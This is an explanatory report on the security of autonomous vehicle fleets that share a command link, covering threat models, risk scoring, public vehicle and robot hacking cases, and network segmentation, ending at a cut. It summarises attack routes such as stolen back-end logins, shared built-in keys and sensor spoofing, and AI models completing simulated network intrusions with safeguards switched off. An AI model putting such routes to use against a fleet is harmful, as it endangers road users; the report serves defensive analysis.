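# Cyber-Physical Security of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets That Share a Command Link

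## Vehicle fleets, command links and industrial control: the basics

Cyber-physical security is the protection of computer-controlled machinery against people who want to misuse or disable it. Such machinery includes autonomous vehicle fleets, which are groups of vehicles that one operator runs through shared software and a shared back end. The back end is the operator's servers and staff consoles, which dispatch, advise, update and stop the vehicles. It sends instructions and receives the vehicles' reports over a network path called the command link. Each vehicle steers itself, but all of them depend on these shared parts, so a problem in one part can affect every vehicle at once. At least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, the ride service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of the road in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, and police blamed a "system failure", according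 to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

Factories, pipelines and power stations have used remote supervision for decades, and their engineers have established protections for it. Some of these also work for vehicle fleets, but others fit badly, partly because a vehicle acts on what its cameras and other sensors detect in the street, and an attacker can deceive those sensors without a network connection.

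### The kinds of fleet

Robotaxis are the autonomous fleets most people have encountered. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Autonomous haul trucks at mines work on private land and in much smaller fleets. The Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia has 78, according to *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (The Construction Index, 2026). The manufacturer CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 autonomous mining trucks by August 2026, but that figure is its cumulative sales, not the size of one fleet (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*).

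Driverless trucks carry freight between depots on public highways, and their weight makes any collision worse. Drones deliver parcels and inspect power lines, but they cannot pull over and stop as a truck can. Warehouse robots move goods indoors and usually communicate over the building's own wireless network. Legged robots patrol industrial sites where wheels would get stuck.

A vehicle's security depends a good deal on who can get near it. Gates at mines and warehouses can keep outsiders away from the vehicles, but a robotaxi operates in public, where anyone can walk up to it, ride in it or put something in its path.

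### One vehicle and its control loop

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi's software as a chain of modules. The car runs through this chain many times a second while it is moving.

Waymo's cars sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads*, the lidar covers all directions out to 300 meters. The software then works out where the car is on its map, groups the raw data points into objects, labels the objects and predicts where each will be over the next few seconds. A parked van, for example, is labeled and predicted to stay put. Waymo says a driving situation can involve hundreds of objects, each with several possible next moves.

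Planning goes from coarse to fine. A behavior planner picks an action from a fixed set, such as waiting or overtaking. If it picks overtaking, a path planner draws a collision-free line around the van, and a trajectory planner adds the speed for each stretch of the line. A control module then turns the trajectory into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

Shi and colleagues treat interpretation as part of sensing, but separating the two is useful for security because an attacker can target either one. An attacker can corrupt the measurement, for instance with a false laser echo, or leave the measurement accurate and exploit how the software interprets it, for instance with a misleading picture on the van's rear door. Either way, the error affects later stages. Even a good planner will plan for an empty road if it receives a description of one.

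When the car cannot or should not continue driving, its software brings it to a minimal risk condition. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' regulations, defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash.

### What the back end adds

The loop can get the car past the van, but it does not determine where the car should go. California's rules make the same distinction. Their definition of the "dynamic driving task" includes steering, braking, watching the road and planning maneuvers, but not scheduling trips or choosing destinations and waypoints. In a fleet, the schedules, destinations and waypoints come over the command link.

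People at the back end can also step in. In remote assistance, a distant person gives a vehicle advice or a new goal while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two by which stage of the vehicle's control loop processes the human's input. Input that enters at the sensing or planning stage is assistance, while input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators is driving. The operator's equipment does not determine the category. For example, when a car's software cannot tell whether a dark patch on the road is a shadow or an obstacle, a distant operator might use a steering wheel and pedals to "drive" straight over it on the screen. This is assistance if the car takes the input only as evidence that the patch is harmless and then does its own driving.

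The usual division of labor looks like this:

| Matter | On board | Over the command link |
|---|---|---|
| Which trip to make, and where to | Carries out the order | Back end assigns it |
| Route | Plans a path to the destination | Back end may set waypoints or areas to avoid |
| What an object is | Perception software labels it | Remote assistant may clarify |
| Whether to wait or overtake | Behavior planner chooses | Remote assistant may suggest or approve |
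| Steering, throttle, brakes | Control module | Only in remote driving |
| When to stop for safety | Software seeks a minimal risk condition | Staff may order a stop |
| Which software to run | Installs what arrives | Back end issues it |

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) draws on interviews with experts to reconstruct the fairly standard course of a request for help. The vehicle recognizes a problem and notifies a remote operator while it carries out a minimal risk maneuver. The operator connects, assesses the scene and decides whether to assist the vehicle or drive it remotely. The vehicle is typically stationary when the operator takes over. Afterwards, the vehicle resumes driving itself, and the operator watches for a while, ready to intervene again, before the two disconnect. Practice varies. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that stays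 in control of itself throughout, even while it waits for an answer.

A remote assistant who only gives advice can still cause harm. If the assistant marks an area as drivable, the software may disregard an object it has already detected there. Shi and colleagues warn that this can compromise collision avoidance, and they want the human to keep watching in such cases until the vehicle is back in conditions it can handle. An impostor at the assistant's console would have the same influence over the car without controlling its brakes directly.

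Other commands go to many vehicles at once. When emergency officials in California declare an area off limits, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. An over-the-air update is new software that the operator sends by radio instead of by cable in a workshop. It can change a vehicle more than any advice can, because it can replace the control loop's code on every vehicle that installs it.

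A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or attack disables many units at once because they share a part. Such failures deserve separate treatment because an average failure rate doesn't show how many units fail together. Suppose that each of 4,000 cars breaks down independently on one day in a thousand. The operator then has about four cars a day to collect, and will practically never have twenty. Now suppose that the cars themselves never fail, but a server they all need fails on one day in a thousand and strands every one of them. The long-run average is still four cars a day, but all 4,000 are stranded on the same day, roughly every three years, which is too many for any recovery crew to handle.

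### A plant with one tank

Industrial control also pairs a local machine with a distant supervisor. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the usual parts of such a system in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or changes something physical. A heated tank in a chemical plant can illustrate how the parts fit together.

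A sensor measures the temperature of the liquid. A programmable logic controller, which is a small, rugged computer, compares the measurement with a target of, say, 80 °C and opens or closes a steam valve to correct the difference. It repeats this at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process. In the control room, an operator watches the temperature on a screen and can raise the target to 85 °C. The controller then adjusts the valve automatically to reach the new target. The operator sets the goals and the controller makes the moment-to-moment adjustments, much as a back end sets goals for a vehicle that controls its own movement.

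A safety system with its own sensor, logic and shut-off valve operates alongside the controller. If the temperature passes a fixed limit, perhaps 110 °C, the safety system cuts off the steam, whatever the controller commands. Designers often keep it independent so that a controller failure cannot disable it too. Historically they connected it to nothing else, though NIST notes that some modern safety systems exchange data with the control system.

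The shut-off valve is fail-safe, meaning that a loss of power, signal or control leaves the equipment in a safe state. A spring pushes the valve shut, and only a live signal holds it open. Many designs add a watchdog timer, a clock that triggers a safe action if an expected signal does not arrive in time. If the controller's program freezes, its regular signal stops, the timer runs out and the valve closes, shutting off the steam.

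Pipelines, power grids and railways resemble vehicle fleets more closely than a single tank does, because one control center supervises equipment spread over a wide area, often by radio. In NIST's railway example, the center collects reports from each section of track and can stop a train before it enters a flooded section.

### Accidents and adversaries

The tank's safety system guards against accidental failures such as worn parts, frozen programs and operator mistakes. Engineers call this safety, and use "security" for protection against adversaries, who choose their moment, look for the weakest point and try again when they fail. The same valve may serve both purposes, but the reasoning behind it differs. Safety engineers can often assume that faults are independent. If each of two sensors gives a false reading in one hour out of 10,000, both will do so in the same hour only about once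 in 100 million hours. But an intruder who has learned to falsify one sensor can quickly falsify an identical one. For this reason, NIST cautions that the extensive redundancy in supervisory systems may not be enough against a malicious attack.

An intruder can also combine changes that would hardly ever occur together by chance. NIST's list of possible incidents includes altered alarm thresholds, interference with safety systems, and false information that hides the changes from operators. At the tank, an intruder could set the alarm limit far above 110 °C and keep the screen showing a steady 80 °C. Since no defense protects against every possible attacker, security work starts with a threat model, which is a description of who might attack, what access and skill they have, and what they want.

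In office computing, data secrecy is a high priority. Industrial plants typically rank integrity (correct data and commands) and availability (a system that keeps working) above secrecy, and human safety above everything. A stranger learns very little from finding out that a tank is at 80 °C, but a controller that is wrong or offline for a few minutes can ruin a batch or injure someone. Many processes run continuously, so staff cannot simply reboot a faulty machine, and they schedule outages days or weeks ahead. A password becomes a hazard if it keeps an operator from the screen in an emergency. NIST writes, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

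Most of this ordering also applies to fleets. Secrecy matters more for them than for a boiler house because their cameras film the public all day, but a forged command to a moving car is still worse than a leaked recording.

### What the borrowed protections assume

Segmentation divides a network into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same protection needs, and connects them only through controlled channels called conduits. At the chemical plant, the office computers and the controller are in separate zones, so an infected attachment opened in the accounts department has no direct path to the steam valve. Segmentation assumes that harm arrives through the network. This is nearly true for the tank, because its temperature sensor is bolted on behind a locked gate. Once the wiring and the network are secure, there is little reason to doubt the reading.

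An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and others. It is practical only if the system can work alone. The tank can, because its controller needs nothing from outside once it has its target. Even so, industrial control systems have become less isolated. Early ones were separate from other networks and ran on specialized hardware with proprietary protocols. Owners then wanted business connections and remote access, so they adopted standard computers and network protocols, which, according to NIST, left the systems with "significantly less isolation."

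Fail-safe design assumes that a safe state exists and that the trigger can be trusted. A steam-heated tank, for example, cools down harmlessly when its steam is shut off, and the trigger is a thermometer reading that crosses a fixed limit. Some machines, such as an airliner in flight, have no safe "off" state, so they need fail-operational equipment, which keeps working after a failure, perhaps at a reduced level.

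All of these assumptions hold less well for vehicles, partly because vehicles move in public. A car can stop in a parking bay or in the middle lane of an expressway, but only the first is comparable to a tank with its steam off. Whether a stopped car is safe depends on where it is, the traffic and how long it stays there.

Autonomous fleets also need the command link. A robotaxi that loses contact with its back end may well finish its current maneuver, and perhaps the trip. But it will not be assigned new passengers, get remote help when its software cannot resolve a situation, or receive instructions to avoid a fire. An operator can limit what the link can do and protect it, but cannot remove it permanently and still run a fleet.

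Vehicles act on what they perceive, and anyone can alter the streets they drive on. A perception attack changes what a vehicle's sensors measure or what its software concludes from those measurements. The attacker may use spoofing, which feeds a receiver or sensor a false signal, or jamming, which hides the true signal in noise. A printed sign in the wrong place may also work, and it requires no transmitter. These attacks don't pass through a conduit, so neither segmentation nor an air gap stops them. The fail-safe is also vulnerable, because the car often relies on the same compromised perception to decide whether to stop or drive on.

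## Threat models: who could attack a fleet, by what route and to what end

A car thief has to reach the car, but someone who wants to disrupt a fleet can either walk up to one of its vehicles or break into the back end from another continent. A threat model for a fleet therefore has to cover people with a wider range of skills and purposes than one for a private car.

### Attackers and their aims

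An attacker at the roadside needs the least skill. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilized robotaxis by placing traffic cones on the cars' hoods. They used no computer, but each cone stopped only one car, and a passer-by could lift it off.

Criminals mostly want money, and extortion is the obvious way to get it from a fleet. A gang that can immobilize the vehicles can demand payment for releasing them, and the operator loses fares for every hour it refuses. A gang might also send a driverless truck to the wrong depot and steal its cargo. It has little reason to crash anything, since a crash destroys vehicles it could hold for ransom and brings a much larger police investigation.

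Insiders can attack a fleet using access they already have. A remote assistant can advise vehicles, a dispatcher can send them places, and some engineers can release software to all of them. An insider may act out of a grudge or for a bribe. An insider who is tricked into giving away a password gives an outsider the same access.

A manufacturer can usually update a vehicle for years after selling it, and its government may be able to compel it to misuse that ability. A Norwegian test of Chinese-made buses made this worry public in 2025, and it has since affected the trade in robots. *Гуманоидов из Китая уличили в шпионаже и объявили угрозой нацбезопасности* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the United States had banned sales of Chinese humanoid robots over fears of hijacked controls, stolen data and falsified updates. The public evidence is stronger for spying than for sabotage. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches,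 founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, found that robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree were streaming data to servers in China without disclosure. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the stream could include sound, images and spatial data.

Hostile states can break into a fleet long before they intend to act. They might want to block a city's streets during a crisis, or follow particular people through the fleet's cameras. They are also the most likely of the remote attackers to want to cause crashes.

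The vehicle's safety design makes some of these aims easier to achieve than others. Stopping a vehicle is the easiest, because its software already stops it when something is wrong, and an attacker only has to trigger that response. To misdirect a vehicle, the attacker has to send an order that looks like any other. Crashing one is harder because the on-board software still works to prevent collisions, so the attacker has to replace that software or spoof the sensors it relies on. Spying needn't change the vehicle's behavior, so it can go unnoticed for a long time.

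### Routes into the fleet

*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) sorts attacks on connected vehicles by layer: sensors, the network inside the vehicle, radio communication, and cloud services. In this account, attacks on the cloud layer can affect the most vehicles. A malicious update could reach every vehicle in a fleet, and corrupted map data could misroute many of them. An attacker could also tamper with the data that engineers use to train the perception software, which would introduce the same error into every vehicle.

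A supplier can be an easier target than the operator. Because the operator has approved the supplier's component, malicious code inside it may pass checks that would stop code from an unknown source.

The radio link matters most for drones, which cannot simply halt where they are if they lose contact. In *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility*, Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues (2026) list threats to the command link of automated aircraft, including forged commands, hijacked sessions, and jamming while an aircraft's connection passes from one ground station to the next. They also list stolen credentials for the cloud services behind the link. The survey catalogs known and foreseen weaknesses but does not show how often anyone exploits them.

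A captured vehicle is useful to an attacker mainly for the keys and passwords stored in it. The attacker can buy, rent or steal one and spend months taking it apart in private to find them. Secrets unique to that vehicle compromise only that vehicle, but if the manufacturer put the same key in every unit, the attacker gains access to all of them. The attacker may also be able to reach the servers through the captured vehicle, because they are set up to accept its connections.

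Sensor deception, which avoids the network altogether, usually works from nearby and on one vehicle at a time.

### Scoring a threat

ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity published in 2021, gives the car industry a method for deciding which of these combinations deserve money and attention. An analyst names something worth protecting, describes the damage its loss would cause, and traces the paths by which an attacker could cause that damage. The analyst then rates the impact of the damage and the feasibility of each path, and combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5. The company can avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for example) or accept it.

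UN Regulation 155 makes this kind of analysis a legal requirement in the countries that apply it, which include the EU members, the UK, Japan and South Korea but not the United States. These countries approve a new vehicle type only if the manufacturer runs a certified cybersecurity management system and has assessed the vehicle's risks. The regulation's annex lists threats that the manufacturer must consider, beginning with those involving back-end servers: staff who abuse their privileges, intruders who get in over the internet, and outages that affect vehicles on the road. The regulation has no formula for scoring risks, and manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 for that.

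In one hypothetical attack, an outsider steals an employee's login to a robotaxi operator's back end and orders all 1,000 cars in the fleet to stop at once during the evening rush.

ISO/SAE 21434 has four categories of impact on road users (safety, financial, operational and privacy), each rated negligible, moderate, major or severe. Some of the cars will be in fast lanes when they stop, and a driver who hits one from behind could die, so the safety impact is severe. The operational impact is also severe because the cars no longer drive.

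The standard offers several methods for rating an attack's feasibility. The most detailed one assigns points for each factor that makes an attack difficult, so a low total means an easy attack. The points below come from the standard's example scale, and the judgments are illustrative.

| Factor | Judgment for the stolen login | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a month | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
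| Knowledge of the system | Confidential details of how staff issue commands | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy, since the servers are always online | 1 |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer | 0 |
| **Total** | | **18** |

On that scale, a total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The stolen login therefore has medium feasibility. In the standard's example matrix, severe impact and medium feasibility give a risk value of 4, which few companies would accept. If the operator requires a second employee to approve any fleet-wide stop, the attacker needs two logins at the same time, so the window of opportunity changes from easy (1 point) to difficult (10 points). The total rises to 27, feasibility falls to very low, and the risk value drops to 2.

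The numbers are less exact than they look, because two analysts could reasonably score the same attack differently. A second analyst who thought a merely proficient attacker could manage the original attack in a week would give 3 points for expertise and 1 for time. That would bring the total to 12, making the feasibility high and the risk value 5.

A more serious problem for fleets is that the example scales do not account for the number of vehicles. If the intruder used the stolen login to stop only one car on an expressway, someone could still die, so the impact would still be severe and the risk value would remain 4. A company may add its own categories, and EVITA, a European research project on vehicle security that ended in 2011, offers a precedent. It reserved its highest severity level for life-threatening or fatal injuries involving multiple vehicles.

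Regulation 155 also leaves a gap in who must do the analysis, because it places its duties on manufacturers and doesn't directly bind an operator that buys finished cars and runs its own dispatch servers. Eslami and Yu add that both frameworks assume components behave predictably. They consider the frameworks strong on networks and hardware, but poorly suited to vehicles in which AI agents remember passengers' preferences and propose driving strategies.

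### Why sharing changes the risk

The missing number matters because attacks, like the breakdowns described earlier, can cause the same average loss whether they hit cars one at a time or all at once. Suppose each of the 1,000 cars has a 0.001 chance of being compromised in a given year. The expected loss is then 1,000 × 0.001, or one car a year.

If the cars fail independently, the actual number stays close to that average. The operator loses no cars in about 37% of years, and loses ten or more in a single year about once in nine million years. The chance of losing 100 or more in a year is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶¹.

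If each of 1,000 cars has an independent 0.001 chance of being lost to an attack in a given year, the operator loses one car a year on average. If one shared server carries that 0.001 chance instead, the operator loses all 1,000 cars in an average of one year out of 1,000 and none in the other years. The expected loss is the same, but the standard deviation, which measures how much losses vary from year to year, rises from about 1 car to about 32.

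Real fleets lie somewhere between the two. Reliability engineers describe the middle ground with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for nuclear plants. It splits a unit's total failure probability *p* into an independent part and a part that strikes all the units at once. Beta (β) is the second part's share of the total:

β = *p*(common) / *p*(total)

The model was meant for backup equipment. Suppose two cooling pumps each have a 0.001 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in a million. If β is 0.05, there is a 0.00005 chance that a shared cause such as a flooded room disables both. A double failure is then about 50 times as likely, so the second pump helps much less than it would if failures were independent.

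With β at 0.1, the fleet of 1,000 would lose an average of 0.9 cars a year to independent compromises and 0.1 to shared ones. The chance of losing the whole fleet in a year is β × *p*, or one in 10,000.

For pumps and similar hardware, engineers estimate β from failure records and engineering checklists, and typical values run from about 1% to 10%. β is probably much higher for attacks than for breakdowns because an attacker will deliberately look for the shared part, but there are too few recorded attacks to estimate it. The model also assumes that a shared failure affects every car, while an actual attack might reach only the cars in one city or those with a certain software version.

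Sharing can also raise *p* itself, because a server becomes more attractive to criminals as it commands more cars. Suppose a break-in costs a gang $50,000 in labor and each stranded car is worth $100 in ransom. Attacking one car would lose money, but the same effort spent on a server that commands 1,000 cars would bring in $100,000, for a profit of $50,000. A worn pump, by contrast, doesn't become more likely to fail because more equipment depends on it.

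The argument for sharing is that one server is easier to defend than 1,000 separately maintained computers. A specialist team can watch it around the clock and correct a flaw for every vehicle within hours. If that work cuts the server's yearly chance of compromise from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the expected loss falls from one vehicle a year to 0.01, although a successful attack could still compromise all 1,000 vehicles.

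### What attackers and researchers have done

Public cases support the concern about shared systems, but far more of them are demonstrations than attacks. Of the main cases below, only the false taxi orders in Moscow were malicious.

On 1 September 2022, hackers got into the Russian ride service Yandex Taxi and caused a traffic jam by ordering dozens of drivers to the same address on Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road into central Moscow. Newsweek reported that the company confirmed the bulk orders and said it had fixed the flaw. The attackers could not steer the cars, but they didn't need to, because the human drivers followed the app's instructions. A driver might notice the crowd of other taxis and turn away, but a driverless car would follow the order unless its operator had written software to detect such a pattern.

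In March 2017 the security researcher Jason Hughes found a chain of flaws leading to "Mothership", the server through which Tesla communicates with its cars. Hughes could get information about any Tesla and send it commands using the car's identification number, which another Tesla database supplied. A writer at the car news site Electrek sent Hughes the number of a personal Model S and got back its exact location. In a demonstration for Tesla, Hughes moved a parked car on the other side of the country. Hughes reported the flaws to the company, whose head of software security phoned within minutes.

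A Tesla executive later told the US Congress that nobody had ever taken control of the company's vehicles and that outsiders cannot reach the driving controls. Electrek called the denial inaccurate. The disagreement is partly about what counts as control. Hughes could send the commands the server could send, but that is different from steering a car at highway speed, which researchers came close to doing with a Jeep in 2015. The distinction is less reassuring for a robotaxi, because its server is supposed to tell it where to go.

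Two later cases began at ordinary websites. In June 2024, Sam Curry and three other researchers found that Kia's web systems did not properly check who was entitled to manage a car. Starting from a license plate, they could locate, unlock and start most Kias built since about 2013, millions of cars in all, and obtain the owner's name and address. In November 2024, Curry and Shubham Shah got into a Subaru staff portal that gave similar control over connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. The portal also held a year of each car's location history, accurate to within a few meters. Subaru closed the hole within a day, and Curry and Shah published their findings in January 2025. Neither system gave access to steering or brakes, but both would have been very useful to a stalker.

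On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Unitree robots. It affected two four-legged models and two humanoids, and gave anyone in radio range complete control of the robot's computer. Every robot accepted the same built-in keys, so a compromised robot could find and take over others nearby without human help. Makris and Finisterre published only a harmless demonstration that restarted a robot. They had first contacted Unitree in May, and IEEE Spectrum reports that the company stopped answering them in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

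*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports a related weakness in a production humanoid, which protected its data with two layers of proprietary encryption but relied on fixed keys. At the end of 2025, researchers at the annual congress of the German hacker association CCC presented a flaw in the cloud management service that let them take over any Unitree G1 humanoid connected to the internet, even from outside radio range.

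In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed flaws in Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot that involved both Bluetooth and the cloud. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), one attack needed secret key material unique to each robot, which should have limited the damage to one machine. But Unitree's shared cloud service would supply that material to anyone with a valid account, because it didn't check whether the account owned the robot. Laflamme tested the spread from robot to robot on only two G1s in one room, so the test shows that spread is possible but is little evidence of how an outbreak would develop in a warehouse. Unitree corrected the ownership check in July 2026, which blocks the attack as Laflamme demonstrated it, but no version of the robot's own software has been confirmed to fix the remaining flaws.

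| Case | Who | Access gained | Machines exposed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2017 | Researcher | Data and commands through the central server | Any car in the fleet | None |
| Yandex Taxi, 2022 | Unknown attackers | False orders to drivers | Several dozen drivers received them | Traffic jam |
| Kia, 2024 | Researchers | Locate, unlock, start; owners' data | Millions of cars | None |
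| Subaru, 2025 | Researchers | As with Kia, plus a year of locations | Connected cars in three countries | None |
| Unitree, 2025 | Researchers | Full control of the robot's computer | Four models, within Bluetooth range | None |
| Unitree, 2026 | Researcher | Full control of the robot's computer | One model; spread tested on two robots | None |

The last column is only partly reassuring, because spies, unlike researchers, don't publish what they find, and a company that missed a flaw may also have missed someone exploiting it. None of these cases involved a driverless taxi fleet. The Baidu failure in Wuhan, which police attributed to a fault, is still the best indication of what a mass stop would look like.

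### Cheaper break-ins

Hughes needed unusual skill and persistence to reach Tesla's server, and AI models can now provide some of both. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network that AISI had built. The model finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

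AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. Its office, management and research computers were in separate areas, its internal traffic was encrypted or signed, and software monitored it for malicious programs. The task was to gain administrator control of the research area, starting with a network connection but no password. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

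Several conditions made the test easier than a real intrusion. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and that no defenders, human or AI, were responding to alarms. Security staff might have noticed a 15-hour attack and stopped it before it finished. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, which a fleet's back end would almost certainly use, so the success rate doesn't apply directly to fleets. However, AISI noted that a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

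Attacks outside the laboratory are so far less inventive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and at lower cost, often with cheap open models. After the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described the progress of these models as changing the risk calculation for every organization. Vehicles and robots have a related problem because they run on embedded software. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reported that AI now finds flaws in this kind of software faster and at lower cost than people can.

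The scoring table gives an estimate of the effect on the robotaxi scenario. If an AI model does the technical work in under a day, the time score falls from 4 to 0. If the person running it needs only to be proficient, the expertise score falls from 6 to 3. The total then drops from 18 to 11, which raises feasibility from medium to high and the risk value from 4 to 5. This estimate takes the Zero Energy result at face value and does not adjust for the absence of defenders, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Requiring a second approver still helps, but less than before. With that rule in place, using the AI model lowers the total from 27 to 20 and raises the risk value from 2 to 3.

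## Network segmentation in the vehicle and the back end

The easier break-ins become, the more an operator gains from limiting how far each one can go. Segmentation confines an intruder who takes over one machine to that machine's zone. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other federal bodies, describes segmentation as often the primary line of defense in industrial plants, because it limits the "blast radius" of any one compromise.

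### Levels, zones and conduits

Many plants start from the Purdue model, which Theodore Williams and colleagues at Purdue University developed around 1990 as a general plan of a manufacturer's computer systems. Security engineers adopted its levels later. ISA's *Building a Resilient World*, from the International Society of Automation, describes the model as a way to group technologies by how critical they are to the physical process. The heated tank from earlier would fill the levels like this:

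| Level | Usual contents | At the heated tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, steam valve |
| 1 | Basic control | Programmable logic controller |
| 2 | Supervision of one area | Operator's screen |
| 3 | Operations for the whole site | Production schedule, stored measurements |
| 4 | Business systems | Orders, accounts, email |
| 5 | The wider company | Headquarters network, internet connection |

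NIST recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between adjacent levels. An office computer at Level 4 then cannot contact the tank's controller at Level 1, and an intruder who starts in the office has to break through each level in turn. Many plants also put a demilitarized zone (DMZ), a small network of intermediary servers, between Levels 3 and 4. If the accounts department needs the tank's production figures, a Level 3 server copies them to a server in the DMZ, and the accountants read the copy.

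Logins need the same separation as traffic. In one of NIST's example designs, office staff and plant staff log in through different servers. CISA goes further and advises against any direct trust between the two login systems. It warns that intruders such as Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, can steal an office network's login data and use any credentials shared with the plant to get past the firewall.

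The other common scheme comes from IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. It groups equipment into zones by risk, so two machines at the same Purdue level may belong in different zones. According to the IEC, which publishes the series, a plant's owner assesses the risk of each zone and conduit and assigns each a target security level.

Levels 1 to 4 describe the attacker that a zone should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and general skills, while Level 3 assumes sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems. Level 4 assumes attackers who also have extensive resources and strong motivation, as a hostile state would.

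Requirements become stricter with each level. For staff logins, Level 1 requires the system to identify and authenticate every user, and Level 2 requires a separate identity for each person. At Level 3, anyone who connects from an untrusted network needs a second proof of identity, such as a code from a hardware token, and at Level 4 everyone does. The standards distinguish the target level from the level the equipment can support and the level the finished installation achieves.

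### The same scheme for a fleet

Neither scheme had vehicle fleets in mind. In January 2026, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed expanding the agency's guide to cover more kinds of system, with transit among the examples, and to say more about cloud computing. The principles still carry over. A robotaxi operator could divide its vehicles and back end into these zones:

| Zone | Contents | What its conduits should let through |
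|---|---|---|
| **In the vehicle** | | |
| Sensors and actuators | Cameras, lidar, steering, brakes | Measurements to the driving computer; movement commands from it alone |
| Driving computer | Perception, planning and control software | Destinations, advice, stop orders and verified updates in; status and requests for help out |
| Telematics unit | Cellular modem and its software | Encrypted traffic with a short list of back-end servers |
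| Passenger systems | Screens, audio, ride controls | Requests to start, stop or open a door; route and arrival time in return |
| **In the back end** | | |
| Dispatch | Trip assignment | Trips, areas to avoid and stop orders to vehicles; positions and availability back |
| Remote assistance | Staff consoles | Advice to a vehicle that has asked for help; video and status from that vehicle |
| Updates | Software release servers | Packages that vehicles request; version reports back |
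| Maps | Map production and storage | Map files to vehicles; reports of changed roads back |
| Office network | Email, accounts, personnel | Copies of reports from a DMZ; nothing to vehicles |

The passenger screen belongs to the least trusted zone because a stranger sits next to it for the whole ride. The design still can't cut that zone off completely, since a passenger who feels ill needs a stop button. The conduit should therefore carry a fixed request, "passenger wants to stop", and the driving computer should choose the place. Someone who takes over the screen can then cause a nuisance by making the car pull over repeatedly, but cannot halt it in the middle lane of an expressway.

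The telematics unit works as the vehicle's DMZ, because everything from outside passes through it. It should relay orders but be unable to create them. If the driving computer itself verifies that each order came from the back end, an intruder in the telematics unit can delay or block orders but cannot forge them. Remote driving, where an operator allows it, needs a separate conduit that stays closed by default, because it lets in steering and braking commands from outside the vehicle.

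It also matters which side starts a connection. Charlie Miller, one of the researchers behind the 2015 Jeep attack, later worked on robotaxi security at Cruise, which was General Motors' robotaxi company at the time. He said in a talk, as reported on the blog of chip-design software maker Cadence, that the Jeep had accepted inbound connections and that Cruise's cars allowed only outbound ones. *zk-ScalHard* (2026) reports that the car industry is taking a similar approach to updates, currently focusing on "pull-based" updates that the vehicle itself requests.

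An outbound-only rule stops a stranger on the internet from contacting a car directly, but data can still flow both ways once the car has opened a connection to the dispatch server. The server sends orders back over that connection, and an intruder on the server can send them too. A data diode, hardware that physically lets data pass in only one direction, would block the intruder's orders but also the operator's.

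CISA also advises designing each zone to keep its critical functions running without outside networks. In a vehicle, that means the driving computer must be able to brake, steer and reach a safe stop when the telematics unit has failed or is disconnected.

### From a shared wire to zones inside the car

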